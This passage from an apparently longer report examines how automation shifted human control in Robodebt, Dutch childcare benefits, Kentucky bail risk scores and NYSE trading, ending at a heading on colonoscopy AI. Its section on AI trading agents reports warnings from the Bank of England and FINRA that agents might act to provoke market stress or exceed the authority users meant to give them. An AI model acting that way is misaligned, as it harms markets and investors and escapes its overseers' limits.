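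The government settled again in September 2025, for up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Attorney-General Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* describes this as potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. About 116,000 people had registered. Eligible members can take a fixed A$1,750 if the government recovered money they did not owe, or A$1,000 in most other cases if they can show some loss. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. People who developed a psychiatric illness after a partner or relative died because of a Robodebt can claim too. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between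 October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

The decisions themselves were fairly easy to reverse. The department could cancel a debt and return the money, and its officers had been checking files by hand only a few years before. But the department needed a large program to work out which debts were based on averaging, and a refund did little for someone who had spent a year afraid of debt collectors.

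### The law that Australia promised

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, agencies would explain in plain language where they use automation, publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. The Commission also wanted a body with the power to audit such systems.

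The government agreed in 2023 to consider the framework, as Brookes reports in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*, and consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. It was still considering the framework in August 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government again said it would develop one, under the attorney-general's direction.

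Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, lost patience and introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones and provide quick reviews. Private members' bills seldom become law in Australia without government support. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney gives a recent reason to act quickly. She writes that for most of a year an algorithm determined older people's care funding, and staff could not overrule it even when it was wrong. The government has since allowed corrections, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect".

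Some narrower rules exist. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials who commission new laws, requires express legal authority for any system that makes administrative decisions under legislation. According to HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025), organisations must also describe automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Neither rule would necessarily have stopped Robodebt, because its officials already had advice that they needed a new law and told cabinet that they didn't.

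### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, than in Robodebt. People often mention the two together as cases of algorithms that ruined families.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and checked later whether they had qualified. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. Officials also picked out families without using the model. In 2014 they stopped payments to around 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used of fraud.

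Until October 2019, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs. A parent who had received €10,000 could owe all of it if she could not account for €200 of her share. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts.

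If the tax authority had selected families by lottery, the burden would have fallen less heavily on foreigners, but each selected family would have faced the same ruinous demand, so fixing the model would not have been enough. In Australia, by contrast, the software's calculation produced the false debts, though officials had chosen that calculation.

### Bad policy or a loss of control?

One could object that Robodebt is weak evidence that governments lose control to their machines, because the software never prevented anyone from stopping the scheme. Its central method was division, which a clerk can do by hand. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff used the tax office's figures to claim debts from people who did not reply. Ministers approved the scheme, officials concealed its legal problem, and a minister ended it with an announcement.

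But the objection leaves out how much the policy depended on automation. If officers had reviewed each file, the department could not have pursued 20,000 people a week, and without that volume there would have been no large savings to promise. Automation also removed the officer who used to read the file before the department claimed a debt. Discretion moved to the system's designers, as in the Dutch grants office, and they never met the woman who lost her job in December. If the department had used software only to find mismatches and left officers to check them, the same technology would have done little harm.

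Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments need clerks, and that clerks can refuse. Colleen Taylor, a frontline worker, tried to refuse and took her objections to the head of the department, but the scheme went on without her agreement. She later gave evidence to the Commission. Without automation, the department would have had to ask her colleagues to sign false debts one at a time, thousands of times a week. It is hard to know how many would have refused, since staff did carry out the manual version.

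Recipients lost control. They kept the formal right to appeal, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation, and few people can challenge a sum without knowing where it came from. Those who did reach the tribunal or a court had the advantage that the rule was simple. Amato's lawyers only had to show that dividing a year's pay by 26 does not reveal what someone earned in a particular fortnight. They would have found it harder to expose a mistake in a statistical score, or in the work of the AI agents with which the United Arab Emirates plans to run half its government.

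## Risk scores in Kentucky's bail decisions

Since 1976, Kentucky has used a score to help judges decide who waits for trial in jail, according to *Who Decides*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011 the state legislature added advice on how to use the score. Judges followed this advice in some cases, ignored it in many others and later drifted back towards their old habits. Unlike the Australian officials whom Robodebt bypassed, they kept effective control over the decision, but many defendants would have been better off if the judges had followed the advice more often.

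### Twelve questions and a phone call

After an arrest, a judge can release the defendant until trial on a promise to return, or set money bail, a sum he must pay before he leaves. If he can't pay, he stays in jail although no court has convicted him. In most American states, a company can put up the money for a fee, but Kentucky bans that business.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges make bail decisions. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviews him, calculates his risk score and phones a judge. On the call, which does not include the defendant, the judge hears the charges and an account of the incident, then decides within a few minutes.

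Kentucky's court officials built the score themselves from records of past defendants. The score is a sum of points used to predict "pretrial misconduct", which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before trial. From March 2011 to June 2013, the points were as follows.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
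| Current charge is a serious felony (class A, B or C) | 1 |
| Another criminal case already pending | 7 |
| Open warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 |
| Earlier missed date in a criminal traffic case | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
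| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. A man with a pending case, an old misdemeanor conviction, a drug problem and one missed court date would score 7 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 13 points, a moderate risk. If he also had no job and nobody to support him, he would score 14 and be a high risk. The officer told the judge only the level, so she could not see that he had missed the moderate level by one point. The level also did not distinguish between a man who might forget a hearing and one who might attack somebody, because the score counted both as misconduct.

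### What the 2011 law asked of judges

Kentucky's jails and prisons had filled up between 2000 and 2010, and the legislature wanted fewer people in them. House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, which had been optional until then. It recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

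About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, whereas judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching their existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of scores below 14. The choice of 14 was therefore political, because statistics can't determine how much risk to accept, whether in bail or in bank lending. The struggle over control in Kentucky was between legislators and judges, and legislators used the score to push judges towards leniency.

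### Back to old habits

In the first major study of the results, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, law professor Megan Stevenson (2018) used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions before and after the law and follow them over the next few years. According to The Intercept's (2020) account of her findings, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, with larger increases for those at low or moderate risk. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

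The share of defendants released before trial rose by much less than 13 percentage points, presumably because many of the people whom judges excused from paying bail would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and new arrests also increased. Supporters of risk scores had hoped for better results. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm deciding bail by itself could cut the jail population by up to 42% without any increase in crime. But their estimate assumed that the algorithm's decisions would take effect, and in Kentucky judges still made the final decision.

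A comparison over time can confuse the effect of the score with that of other changes, and House Bill 463, at about 150 pages, made several. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed the mix of people who came before a judge. Albright left those offences out of her sample of about 131,000 cases and still found that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail jumped from 31% to about 46%. High-risk defendants saw no similar change. Even in the first two years, judges demanded money in roughly half of the cases in which the law recommended against it.

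Outcomes also depended on where a defendant lived, even though the same state law and scoring system applied throughout Kentucky. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* puts the share of cases subject to money bail at nearly 60% and argues that the place of arrest determines whether people stay in jail.

### Whom the judges made exceptions for

Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), examines which defendants benefited from the law. Judges departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white defendants with similar scores. At the time, judges could see a defendant's race on the case forms, and a name heard over the phone might suggest it. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the law more closely, which widened the statewide gap between Black and white defendants even where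 judges treated everyone in their own courts alike.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites Kentucky as an example of a bail reform that increased racial disparities because of how judges used their discretion. Stevenson, however, found no effect on the racial gap in pretrial detention after accounting for different regional trends. Albright's and Stevenson's findings can both be true, because Albright studied the terms judges set and Stevenson studied who stayed in jail. A judge could require money bail from a Black defendant but not from a similar white one, and the Black defendant could still pay and go home. Albright's 2025 paper does not revisit the comparison.

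### Somebody else to blame

The 2025 paper examines why the recommendation had any effect. Even before June 2011, judges could be told that a defendant was a moderate risk. If software influences people only by informing them, adding a recommendation to release the defendant without bail should have changed nothing.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes cheaper for the judge. In her model, a judge who releases someone without money bail takes the blame if he misses court or commits a crime. If she sets money bail and he pays and then commits one, her caution looks justified. If he cannot pay and stays in jail, nobody can ever find out whether he would have behaved. She does bear some cost for jailing people, but it is usually smaller. Let *m* be the chance of misconduct if she releases him without money bail and *B* the blame she would get for it. Let *d* be the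 chance that money bail keeps him in jail and *J* what jailing him costs her. She then releases him without money bail when

*mB* < *dJ*, which is the same as *m* < *dJ*/*B*.

Suppose that half of defendants cannot pay, and that the judge gives jailing someone a weight of 2 and the blame for a bad release a weight of 10. She will accept a risk of misconduct of up to 0.5 × 2/10 = 10%. If the legislature then recommends release, she can say that she followed its advice. If this halves the blame, her limit rises to 20%, although she has learned nothing new about any defendant. The loan officer who follows her software has the same protection, and people in the laboratory experiments on delegation also seemed to find it easier to act when they were not solely responsible.

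To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, Albright compared defendants just below the cutoff of 14 with those just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, but only those below the cutoff received a recommendation. After the law, falling below the cutoff raised a defendant's chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Some of this increase came from being labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and some came from felony convictions, which were more common above the cutoff. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2 points.

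Some judges may not have asked for the risk level while it was optional, so the law could have given them new information after all. Albright estimates that judges used it in about 80% of cases before the law. Correcting for the rest puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient terms, this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%. The estimate is fairly imprecise because it rests on less than three months of data from before the law.

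She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had a risk score of zero. Judges can tell without software that such people are low risk, yet before the law only 66% were released without money bail. After the law, that share rose by about 15 points.

The recommendation clearly mattered, but it is less clear that it worked by protecting judges from blame. Albright did not measure what judges feared. Some may have released more people because they were following the statute, as judges are expected to. Others may have learned that the legislature regarded "moderate" as safe enough, though this would not explain the change for people with a score of zero. If judges were persuaded by protection from blame, it is also hard to explain why the effect Stevenson measured faded, since they could still cite the legislature's recommendation in 2016. Perhaps they found that voters would blame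 them anyway.

Other evidence suggests that judges and prosecutors worry about departing from a score. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive conditions while they dealt with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who cites the score only when it supports her decision still controls that decision and has another argument for it.

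### How good are the exceptions?

Like a loan officer, a judge may know facts that aren't in the software's data, for example that a defendant missed court last year because he was in hospital. If judges use such knowledge well, the defendants they make exceptions for should behave differently from what the score predicted.

It is hard to check whether a judge's choices improve on the algorithm's. Suppose she releases 70 of 100 defendants, but not exactly the 70 with the lowest scores. To compare her choices with the algorithm's, we would have to know how the 70 lowest scorers would have behaved if released, but she jailed some of them, so they had no chance to miss court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around the problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore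 see similar defendants, and the behavior of those a lenient judge released can be used to estimate how similar defendants jailed by a strict judge would have behaved.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events. The data came from outside Kentucky, so the percentages may not apply there, but the judges' task was much the same.

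This is awkward for a court, because taking away the power to override the risk score would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. An easier remedy would be to tell every judge how the cases in which she overrode the score turned out. At present a bail judge hears about the released defendant who commits a crime, probably from a newspaper, but hardly ever about the hundreds who came back to court as promised. Judges are unlikely to learn to predict behavior from that.

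"Worse than the algorithm" also means worse at predicting misconduct, which may not be a judge's only goal. In Virginia, for example, judges see a risk score when they sentence people for certain nonviolent felonies, and the state hoped to keep the lowest-risk offenders out of prison. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that judges varied greatly in how they used the score and were divided in their opinions of it.

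Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, write that a risk score's effects depend on how judges use it. Their later study of Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But it found no solid evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to rely on the score less over time.

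Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raised their risk scores, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because the young are less to blame for what they do. The leniency was therefore an error by the algorithm's standard but correct by the judges' own. A 19-year-old in Virginia had good reason to prefer a human decision. A Black defendant had less reason to, since judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes.

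### Why judges kept control

Kentucky's bail judges had only minutes for each case and heard about it second-hand, so they had little more time or information than an overworked loan officer. They still kept control because they could easily depart from the recommendation. The law left the decision with them and required only a few words of explanation. Nobody could instruct a judge to leave a suspected error alone in an individual case, as the Swedish caseworkers were instructed to do, and overriding a score was not misconduct for which she could be removed.

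Kentucky's judges also stayed in practice because they still decided every case themselves. If the state had abolished the score in 2013, they could have continued setting bail without it immediately. Instead, the state replaced it that July with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation that uses nine risk factors.

Elections protected the judges' independence from the software but probably made them stricter. Kentucky's voters elect the district judges who take most of these calls. Voters can read about a man who robbed a shop after a judge released him, but not about one who spent three weeks in jail and would have harmed nobody. The accountability that people value in a human decision-maker therefore favored detention. It also gave the defendant no extra hearing, because he was in a cell while two officials discussed him on the phone.

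A Kentucky court also had no competitor. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that keep people in charge to lose out to those that don't, but a judge who ignored the risk score did not lose cases to a quicker judge in the next county. People can keep control of a decision for a very long time when others bear the consequences. In Kentucky, taxpayers paid for full jails, and defendants lost their freedom and sometimes their jobs. Pretrial detention also makes a conviction more likely.

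### Release without a judge

Kentucky's courts have since gone further than the 2011 law for some minor cases. The state's Supreme Court authorised a program, statewide from 2017, under which pretrial officers automatically release many people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a call to a judge. Albright (2025) estimated in *No Money Bail, No Problems* that the program reduced the total hours arrestees spent in detention by 43%. The share who failed to appear in court rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

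This change in detention is much larger than the one the recommendation seems to have produced, although the two policies covered different people, so the figures are not directly comparable. The fixed rule worked because no judge had to agree to each release. Whether the reduction in detention justified the missed hearings depends on how one weighs a missed hearing against days in jail, and a victim whose attacker missed court may weigh them differently from a defendant. But senior judges made that choice openly for a whole class of cases, and they could withdraw the rule by issuing another order.

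The legislature has become less lenient. In 2024 it passed the Safer Kentucky Act over the governor's veto. The act toughens many penalties and restricts charities that pay bail for people who cannot afford it. A legislature that can recommend release for everyone who scores below 14 can also limit that recommendation to those who score below 4. If it did, the judges who frustrated the 2011 law by demanding money bail might protect defendants by choosing not to require it.

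So the judges' freedom to disagree with the software hurt most of the Kentucky defendants on whom they used it, but helped young offenders in Virginia. It helps people when the software, or the politicians who set its cutoff, are harsher than the judge. Robodebt's recipients needed an official who had that freedom. Defendants benefit from it only as long as the courts can keep it, and Kentucky's courts could, because nobody awaiting trial can take his case to a faster court. The New York Stock Exchange's floor traders had no such protection, because investors could send their orders to a faster exchange.

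## The New York Stock Exchange: from floor traders to algorithms

People on the trading floor accounted for about 70% of the New York Stock Exchange's volume in 1990 and 1991, but less than 10% by the middle of 2007, according to *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007). The exchange resisted full automation for years, and it still has a floor. But its customers could send their orders to faster markets, which makes this a clear case of competition removing people from a routine decision.

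### What a specialist decided

The exchange assigned each stock to one specialist, a dealer who stood at a fixed post on the floor. Brokers brought him their customers' orders, and he ran an auction among them. He announced the best prices anyone would buy or sell at, matched the orders by hand, and traded with his own firm's money when nobody else would trade. The exchange also expected him to keep prices from jumping, which sometimes meant buying while others were selling.

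Suppose an order to buy 5,000 shares arrived when the lowest offer was $40.05. The specialist could fill it at that price, ask the brokers around him whether anyone would sell for $40.03, or sell the shares himself. A price of $40.03 would save the customer $100. But the specialist acted last, after seeing what everyone else wanted, and he could use that knowledge against them. In 2004, five specialist firms agreed to pay about $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of their customers.

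Floor traders dealt with the same people every day, so a broker who exploited a colleague could expect worse treatment next time. Hendershott and Moulton cite a study that found trading costs rose when the exchange moved stocks to new places on the floor, which broke up these relationships. Costs took about three months to come back down.

### Why the exchange gave way

The exchange had accepted some orders electronically since 1976, but a specialist still had to execute them. From 2000 it let computers fill orders of up to 1,099 shares, though a customer had to wait 30 seconds before sending another. Electronic rivals such as Archipelago filled orders immediately. Their speed mattered to investors who split a large purchase into hundreds of small ones, or who bought one stock while selling another.

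In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, added to the pressure by adopting an order protection rule. The rule was intended to get investors the best price. If one exchange displayed an offer at $40.03, another could not ignore it and fill a customer's buy order at $40.05. But the rule protected only "fast" markets, those that would automatically trade at the price they displayed. If trading had stayed manual, other exchanges could have ignored a specialist's better price, which made an auction run by people much harder to keep.

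The number of orders was growing too. Labovitz, who worked on the exchange's new system, recalls that managers thought a bigger floor would cost too much, and that no clerk could type 20 keystrokes a second.

The exchange merged with Archipelago in 2006 and introduced its Hybrid Market stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. Computers now filled orders of up to a million shares unless the customer asked for the auction. Specialists could trade through their own algorithms but still ran the opening and closing auctions by hand. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, automatic trading stopped and the specialist took over. Just after the change, automatic trading was available 98.9% of the time.

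### Faster, but not cheaper

Hendershott and Moulton (2011) report in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* that the Hybrid Market cut the time to execute an order from ten seconds to less than one. It also raised the cost of trading, which is usually measured by the spread, the gap between the price at which an investor can buy and the price at which she can sell. In their 2007 draft, they found that spreads on all but the smallest stocks rose by almost 10%, from an average of 5.56 hundredths of a percent to about 6.09. Someone who bought $10,000 of shares and later sold them would have paid about 53 cents more. The floor's share of trading fell from 15% to 11% between the month before the change and the month after.

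Spreads rose because dealers were losing more money to better-informed traders, and they cover such losses by charging everyone more. A specialist who handled orders himself could sometimes avoid trading with better-informed traders, but in the Hybrid Market a computer filled their orders before he could act. Cooperation on the floor also seems to have suffered. Trades among floor traders had carried less risk of these losses than purely electronic trades, and after the change they carried more.

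According to the 2011 paper, prices became less noisy, meaning they followed the stocks' underlying value more closely. The 2007 draft had found wider price swings within five-minute periods, so this benefit may depend on how one measures noise.

An earlier change provides better evidence that automation saves investors money. In 2003 the exchange began updating its displayed prices by computer, a job specialists had done by hand. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld) found that this narrowed spreads on large stocks. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) also concludes that algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, although some kinds may make a crisis worse.

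The Hybrid Market did not bring customers back. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that the exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009. The exchange might have lost even more if it had stayed slow, but automating only made it as fast as its rivals.

### The race for speed

Once computers filled the orders, traders began to compete over thousandths of a second. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) explains why by comparing two investments that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is the E-mini, a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is SPY, a fund whose shares trade around New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute but hardly at all over a thousandth of a second, because news from Chicago takes time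 to reach New York.

When the E-mini's price jumps, a dealer's offer to sell SPY is briefly too cheap. The dealer sends a message to cancel it, and other firms send messages to buy. The exchange processes these one at a time in order of arrival, so the fastest firm gets the profit. The dealer usually loses because it has one message against many, so it widens the spread for everybody.

Firms have spent heavily to win these races. Spread Networks laid a straighter cable between Chicago and New York for about $300 million, which cut the round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Budish and colleagues found that as firms got faster, a typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, while the profit from it stayed about the same.

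Suppose two equally fast firms share opportunities worth 20 a year, and a faster cable costs 6. If only one firm buys the cable, it takes all 20 and keeps 14, while its rival gets nothing. If both buy it, they share the 20 and keep 4 each, instead of the 10 each would have without it. Each firm therefore earns more by buying the cable, whatever its rival does, and the two firms that handed their complaints to software had the same incentive. No firm in this race can ask a person to approve each trade, since a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react.

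Budish and colleagues would remove the reason to race by having exchanges collect orders for a short interval and then match them all at one price, a method they call frequent batch auctions. They suggested an interval of one second in their 2013 draft and a tenth of a second in the version published in 2015. If the E-mini jumps in the middle of an interval, the dealer has time to cancel and every other firm has time to respond. Being a thousandth of a second faster helps only when the jump comes in the last thousandth of a second, which is 1% of a tenth-of-a-second interval. Firms that want the dealer's underpriced shares would also have to outbid one another, which would push the price up to roughly where it should be.

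American stock exchanges have nevertheless kept continuous trading as their main method. They sell fast connections and data feeds, and an exchange that switched alone might lose orders to the others. The cost to any one investor is also small. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill used London Stock Exchange messages to estimate that these races cost investors about 0.005 percent of the value they trade, which comes to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

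### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated this "Flash Crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the summary of their report.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It could have hired a broker or entered the orders by hand, but it used software set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, which the company had made partly by hand, took more than five hours.

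High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's software sell faster. A human seller would probably have noticed that the price was collapsing, but the fund had not instructed its software to take price into account.

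By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago exchange's computers then stopped trading for five seconds, in effect holding a batch auction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, and that an auction sets the price at which trading restarts. The price steadied and began to rise.

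The worst disruption to individual stocks came next. Many dealers had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that people could assess the situation. Those people now had to guess whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Many pulled out of the market. Some traded by hand but could cover only a few securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold. With few buyers left, sell orders were matched with placeholder bids as low as one cent, which dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

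People took the decision back that afternoon, and for a few minutes this made things worse. They were allowed to trade by hand, but they didn't have enough time, information or staff to do it for the whole market.

High-frequency traders got much of the blame for the 2010 flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders dealt in E-mini futures during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. Together with slower dealers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000, and they had no obligation to hold more. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* concluded that without specialists as buyers of last resort, the industry would have to get used to trading halts. But dealers with limited money, whether people or machines, cannot hold up a falling market for long. Specialists were working on 19 October 1987, and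 the Dow Jones index still fell by 22.6% that day.

Beunza and Millo argue in *Blended Automation* (2015) that the New York exchange withstood the Flash Crash better because its automation had preserved the relationships between its traders. Its return to manual auctions gave people time to think, but a stock in a manual auction lost the protection of the SEC's rule. Other exchanges could then keep trading it at worse prices, so one exchange could not slow the market down by itself.

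### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, accidentally bought and sold billions of dollars of shares when its own software malfunctioned. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a piece of code called Power Peg but left it on its servers. A counter stopped the code once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of its software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, it prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new software to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

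From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on these. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to fill customers' orders and, without its counter, kept trading. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm's system as a whole had turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

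Senior staff saw huge positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring program did not display the limit, sent no alerts and could not stop orders. Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. After 45 minutes Knight had about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. The weakened firm merged with a rival the next year.

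Knight's managers had the authority to switch the system off but no procedure for deciding when to do so. The firm was losing $10 million a minute, which left them no time to work one out.

### Limits that work at machine speed

Regulators responded to the Flash Crash with limits that computers enforce. Five weeks later, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Price bands began to replace this rule in 2013. For most large stocks, exchanges reject any trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes, so a stock that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. Trading across the whole market stops if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

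The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, also requires brokers to have automatic controls that block certain orders before they are sent: those of implausible size or price, apparent duplicates, and those that would take the firm over its financial limits. The rule already applied to Knight, whose chief executive had signed a certificate about it five months before the failure. Knight had several such checks, but none at the last point before orders left the firm.

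People choose all these numbers, and the limits work without anyone having to notice a problem. But people can choose the numbers badly. On 24 August 2015, price bands set off nearly 1,300 halts in 471 stocks and funds, and the halts made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. Regulators then adjusted the rules.

### Control over rules

The specialist had discretion over single trades and sometimes used it for his own gain. A price band applies the same rule to every order, and anyone can read that rule and argue about it beforehand. For decisions as small and frequent as share trades, this seems a better form of control than the specialist's discretion. Regulators also have two advantages over courts and benefit offices. A wildly wrong price is easy to recognise, and an exchange can cancel a trade the same evening, whereas a court cannot undo the three weeks a defendant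 has spent in jail.

However, the limits have mostly followed failures. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier mishaps with changes that prevented only the same problem from recurring, and regulators could be criticised for something similar. A price band limits the damage when two algorithms drive each other's prices down, but it gives no advance warning.

Exchanges and trading firms can no longer choose on their own whether to automate. An exchange that went back to specialists would lose its orders, and a firm that slowed down would lose trades to faster rivals. The SEC could still slow everyone at once, for example by requiring batch auctions. But returning the trading to people is no longer realistic. Knight's system alone made almost 1,500 trades a second during its failure.

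The New York Stock Exchange closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of Covid-19 and went on trading electronically (SIFMA, 2020). *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch, found that spreads and pricing errors grew without the floor traders, especially around the opening and closing auctions. Competition had by then removed people from most trades, but they remained where their judgment was still worth paying for. The exchange began to reopen the floor two months later.

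### AI agents that trade

The limits set in the 2010s rest on the assumption that a firm knows roughly what its software is trying to do, which is less certain with AI agents. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, and that many firms using similar models could all sell at once.

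In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It added that people may struggle to retrace the agents' steps. FINRA suggests that firms restrict what agents can do, record their actions and decide where a person should step in. This guidance is for brokers in general and sets no new limits on trading.

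Price bands and order checks would still apply to an agent, because they work regardless of the reason for a trade. But they would not catch an agent that manipulated prices through thousands of trades of ordinary size. A column on the Indian business site NDTV Profit suggests that the next crisis could come from thousands of agents that each do what their designers intended. The Flash Crash looked much like that, though the software involved was far simpler.

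Deskilling could also leave people unable to judge when to step in. Researchers have looked for deskilling among doctors who use AI during colonoscopies.

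## Colonoscopy with AI: what happens to skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over many years, and removes those she finds. AI software can analyze the camera's live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still decides what to remove, so she has delegated much less than a Swedish benefit office or a stock exchange. But if even this help makes doctors worse at finding adenomas by themselves, a hospital could lose the ability to work without the software even though it can still choose to switch it off.

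### Nineteen doctors in Poland

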